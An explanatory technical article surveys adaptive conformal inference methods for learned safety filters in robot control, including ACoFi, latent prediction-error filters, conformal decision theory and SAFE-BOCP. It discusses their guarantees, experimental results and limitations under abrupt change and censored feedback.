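A method could meet the long-run coverage target without looking at the data, by using an infinite margin on nine steps and no margin on the tenth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the long-run guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage also stays near the target at a typical step, but only under a model in which conditions change slowly.

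Experiments suggest that the method usually does better than the worst case. The researchers predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% target and measured coverage over two-year windows. Adaptive margins stayed close to the target for all 12 stocks, while fixed margins clearly missed it for at least four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. These tests used a λ of 0.005, which makes the margin steadier but raises the worst-case limit on excess overruns from three to 21.

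### ACoFi: a threshold that follows the filter's own mistakes

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai apply this update to a safety filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. In their method, ACoFi, a network Q estimates the safety value of taking action a in latent state y. One step later the filter has a new camera image and can recompute that value with the discounted recursion from the first section. If Q predicted 0.5 and the recomputed value is 0.2, the score is 0.3. If the prediction was too pessimistic, the score is 0. The adaptive quantile of these scores is the margin q, and the task policy keeps control only if

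Q(y, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) · l(y)

The next state's value must be at least ε, and the last two terms convert that requirement to the discounted scale. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and a present safety margin l of 1, they add up to 0.118. A q of 0.3 raises the threshold to 0.418. After too many overruns, q becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over regardless of what the task policy proposes.

The theorem implies that, in the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a learned value below ε in at most a fraction α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also conclude that the value stays above ε in at least 1 − α of the task policy's own steps, but this doesn't follow, because the total includes steps under the backup policy. In one of their tests with α = 10%, the backup policy was in control for 463 of 1,000 steps. If all 100 permitted violations fell in the other 537 steps, about 19% of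 the task policy's actions would lead to a value below ε.

That test used CarGoal, a simulated task in which a car must reach a series of goals while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles. The filter worked from camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
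| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 50% | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 40% | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 30% | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, α = 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At its strictest setting, ACoFi had one seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold. Even the loosest setting cut them by more than half while using the backup policy about as often, so ACoFi seems to have intervened at better moments. Both kinds of filter kept the car from reaching most of its goals. The car reached between 20 and 33 goals with each filter across all 25 runs, and these small differences may be chance.

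But an "unsafe step" here is one where the learned safety value is below zero, so neither the theorem nor the table is about collisions. Huriot and colleagues expect the value function to be wrong in some states, because a filtered car visits different places from the car in the training data. If the function overlooks an obstacle, driving into it counts as safe. They used the simulator's true distance to obstacles in training, so they could also have counted real collisions, which would have been more convincing.

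In a simpler test, a Dubins car had to pass two obstacles and reached its goal every time. The car averaged 1.2 unsafe steps in about 600 with a fixed threshold and none with ACoFi. When its speed and steering fluctuated randomly, it averaged 3.4 with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi.

Each test compared ACoFi with only one fixed threshold, which Huriot and colleagues chose to balance safety and task performance. A stricter threshold might have reduced the difference. Zhou and colleagues checked this more carefully for their cruise control filter, using a matched comparison. The updated margin kept the required gap 2.2 percentage points less often than a fixed one, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points less often to 0.6 points more often. They conclude that they can't identify a safety advantage from updating in their data.

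### What ACoFi's authors reply

Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and don't claim that the backup policy is safe. ACoFi determines when to switch to the safest policy available. They argue that early violations provide the feedback that makes the filter more cautious later. If several tasks share the same source of uncertainty, the filter can keep its history, so that early tasks calibrate it for later ones. This approach suits a fleet of warehouse robots if a few minor collisions in the first week are acceptable.

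They also point out that a negative learned value doesn't prove that failure is unavoidable, because the function is an approximation and the same latent may represent several real situations, some of them recoverable. For the same reasons, a positive value doesn't prove that the car is safe. The argument that the car is actually safe therefore depends on their further assumption that errors in the learned value rise when actual danger does.

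### Checking predictions against the next image

Cao and Bansal found a case where this assumption failed. When their car entered the slippery zone, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. ACoFi compares Q with a target computed from the same learned value function. Because both came from training on the old dynamics, they could match even while the car moved much further than predicted.

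Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image. This error rose sharply in the slippery zone, where ensemble disagreement stayed low. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches all latents within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value, and uses that value in its switching rule. It starts with the largest permitted radius and reduces it if predictions are accurate. In the slippery test, this filter turned the car away in time.

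But one-step errors don't measure how wrong the safety value function has become. In the running example, the slippery floor adds 2.5 centimetres to each step but moves the last turning point by 18 centimetres. A filter that searched positions within 2.5 centimetres of the prediction would still intervene about 15 centimetres too late, unless a positive threshold on the value or the geometry of the latent space compensated.

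In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded actions, half from successful attempts and half from failures, in 480 runs across four filters and three conditions. Under ordinary conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented many failures, while ACoFi and a filter without adaptation prevented few. When the world model received images ten steps late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The results are strong, but replayed actions can't show how a task policy would respond to being interrupted.

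A simulated arm that did have a responsive task policy had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When images were delayed or the time step was wrong, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than before, because the task policy hadn't learned to resume after an intervention. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run leaves the vase intact and the robot free to continue, whereas a failure is irreversible.

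Because of the search, each step took about 40 milliseconds on the real arm, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. This is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. To keep the search near realistic latents, Cao and Bansal cap the radius using the errors in calibration runs. For the tomato task, their theorem gives at least a 75% chance that the fraction of steps where the error exceeds the radius is at most 45% plus a term that shrinks over time. The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. If a changed floor causes errors above the cap, the radius can't grow to include them. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

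### Calibrating decisions instead of predictions

A margin that covers every prediction error also covers errors that don't matter. If a robot mispredicts someone on the far side of a square, it doesn't need to give everyone nearby more room. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the robot's decisions directly. A setting c controls how boldly the robot acts, and after each step they update it by the loss ℓ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the decision turned out:

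cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η · (ε − ℓₜ)

Here ε is the permitted average loss and η the step size. The theorem requires the system to be "eventually safe", meaning that some cautious setting c_safe brings the average loss down to ε within K steps, whatever happens. The average loss after t steps is then at most ε + ((c₁ − c_safe)/η + K)/t. If the starting setting c₁ is 0.5 above c_safe, η is 0.05 and K is 20, the average loss over 1,000 steps exceeds ε by at most 3 percentage points.

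In their test, a simulated robot crossed a square among pedestrians from recorded video. With the conformal controller, it took 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of four step sizes. At the smallest, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. A robot that planned around adaptive conformal prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three step sizes tried. Sometimes its sets grew so large that it had no path and stopped, and pedestrians walked into it. The test used only one scene, and it probably exaggerates this problem because recorded pedestrians can't step around a stationary robot. Still, stopping isn't always a safe backup. The planner in *CoCoNav* (2026) brakes only if neither its normal plan nor a contingency plan passes a check with the current error bounds.

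*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the same theory to several machines that must avoid one another. Its feedback is better than ACoFi's because each machine measures, one step later, where the others actually went.

The theory best fits another of Lekeufack and colleagues' tests, in which a simulated robot picks items from a conveyor belt and the controller adjusts the belt's speed to keep failed grasps to at most 5%. It fits because slowing the belt always helps and a dropped item doesn't affect the next grasp. Over 1,000 simulations, the average failure rate stayed within the target. But once a car has passed the last point where it could turn to avoid a crash, no setting helps. The "eventually safe" assumption then fails, unless the loss counts the crash as a single bad step and ignores what follows.

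### A search with a budget for unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone's *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* drops SafeOpt's norm limit and other assumptions about the function, but permits a chosen share of unsafe trials. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running excess that rises after an unsafe trial and falls slightly after a safe one. The excess determines β, SafeOpt's multiple of the standard deviation. An excess of 0.95 gives a β of 1.96. At 1 or above, β is infinite and only the safe seed remains available.

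The guarantee is possible because the algorithm can always return to the seed, a setting known to be safe, and so stop the violations. If measurements are exact, the final share of unsafe trials is certain to be within the limit. If they are noisy, the algorithm also counts narrowly safe results as unsafe, and the guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms with a length scale three times too long. Over 20 trials with a 10% limit, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit and reached about 87.5% of the best possible value. SafeOpt got closer to the best value but violated safety in more than 10% of trials. With the correct kernel and a sufficient norm limit, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83%, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP.

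The guarantee makes the algorithm very cautious after a violation. With the step size from this test, an unsafe trial raises the excess by almost 2, and each safe trial lowers it by only 0.05. If the excess starts at zero and the first trial is unsafe, the algorithm uses the seed for the other 19. The budget must also allow at least one unsafe trial, because the algorithm can't detect a violation before it happens. Zhang and colleagues present this as a deliberate trade-off. Engineers give up the goal of no violations, and they no longer need to know the function's properties.

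### Letting one surprise warn of the next

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method, which uses a Gaussian process to draw conclusions about places the machine hasn't yet reached. The method starts with approximate equations of motion and learns the remaining disturbance, such as wind. It computes a safe region that allows for every disturbance within the model's 95% interval. During flight, new measurements shift the predicted disturbance, and the filter recomputes the probability that the true disturbance is still inside the old interval.

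If new measurements shift the prediction by one standard deviation but leave the standard deviation unchanged, that probability falls from 95% to 83%. A shift of about two standard deviations lowers it to 50%. When it falls below a chosen limit, the backup policy takes over, even if the drone is still well inside its computed safe region. Because nearby points are correlated, unusual wind at one height also reduces confidence at heights just below.

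Fisac and colleagues tested this check on a real quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the floor. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan whose effect was stronger near the ground. With the check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without it, the quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly. In another flight, the first disturbance model was learned from only ten seconds of data and produced a safe region that was too large. The check kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a better model was ready.

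The guarantee covers only the current moment. At each point, the backup policy has at least the chosen probability of keeping the safety value from falling. A stronger version would check the whole boundary of a safe region, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The fan was also a favourable test, because the disturbance grew gradually and the first sign of it was harmless.

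### When the first surprise is too late

If conditions change abruptly, the filter may not have time to update. Suppose the slippery floor begins 1.1 metres from the obstacle's centre. The old filter lets the car drive there because it still puts the last turning point at 1.02 metres, rather than the 1.20 metres needed on the slippery floor. By the time a measurement shows that the floor has changed, the car can no longer avoid the obstacle, so no update rule can help.

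Even with more room, the update takes several steps. Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05. If αₜ is at its target and the filter has seen 100 small errors, the radius reaches the size of the large errors only after four of them. The car covers 30 centimetres in those four steps, so the slippery floor would have to begin at least 1.5 metres from the centre. A larger λ would shorten the delay but make the margin less stable.

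Long-run averages are a poor measure of safety when a single failure is irreversible. At 20 steps per second, a 10% target permits 120 overruns a minute. Most are harmless because the car is far from any obstacle. But if one in a thousand led to a crash, the car would crash about every eight minutes while meeting its target exactly.

If engineers chose a much lower target, such as 0.1%, with a λ of 0.05, one overrun would lower αₜ by about 0.05, and each accurate step would restore only 0.00005. The margin would stay infinite for about 1,000 steps, so the filter would refuse every action for 50 seconds. A smaller λ would avoid such long shutdowns but allow more overruns before the filter reacted.

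### Refused actions leave no outcome

Gibbs and Candès assume that every outcome becomes known, and list delayed outcomes as an open problem. A filter has a harder version, because the outcome of a refused action never becomes known. After a refusal, ACoFi scores its prediction for the backup policy's action instead. With a target of 20%, four accurate predictions about the backup policy offset one overrun under the task policy. If the value network is more accurate for the backup policy's evasive turns than for the task policy's shortcuts, the margin will be too small for the shortcuts.

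Needless interventions can also persist. If a filter wrongly blocks the car from a narrow gap, it collects no evidence that the car could have passed safely. Interventions can slow the task policy's learning too. When Fisac and colleagues started their quadrotor with an untrained controller, it repeatedly dropped towards the floor and the backup policy caught it. They note that flight under the backup policy provided little information about what the learner's own commands would have done. The quadrotor took about a minute to start roughly following its path.

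Statisticians have begun to study incomplete feedback. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024) considers independent cases in which the true answer becomes visible only if it lies inside the predicted set. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this to data that can change arbitrarily. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the answer becomes visible with a fixed probability. A safety filter using a similar scheme would have to carry out some refused actions at random. At the strictest CarGoal setting, giving each refused action a 1% chance of being carried out would let through about five per run. That is acceptable in a simulator or on a conveyor belt, but not in a car near a pedestrian.

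Observed prediction error is less affected by this gap than ACoFi's score is. If the floor has become slippery, the car also moves farther than predicted under the backup policy, so the filter can detect the change without carrying out the refused action. It still can't learn about effects that only the refused action would cause, such as how a block slides when the robot pushes it.
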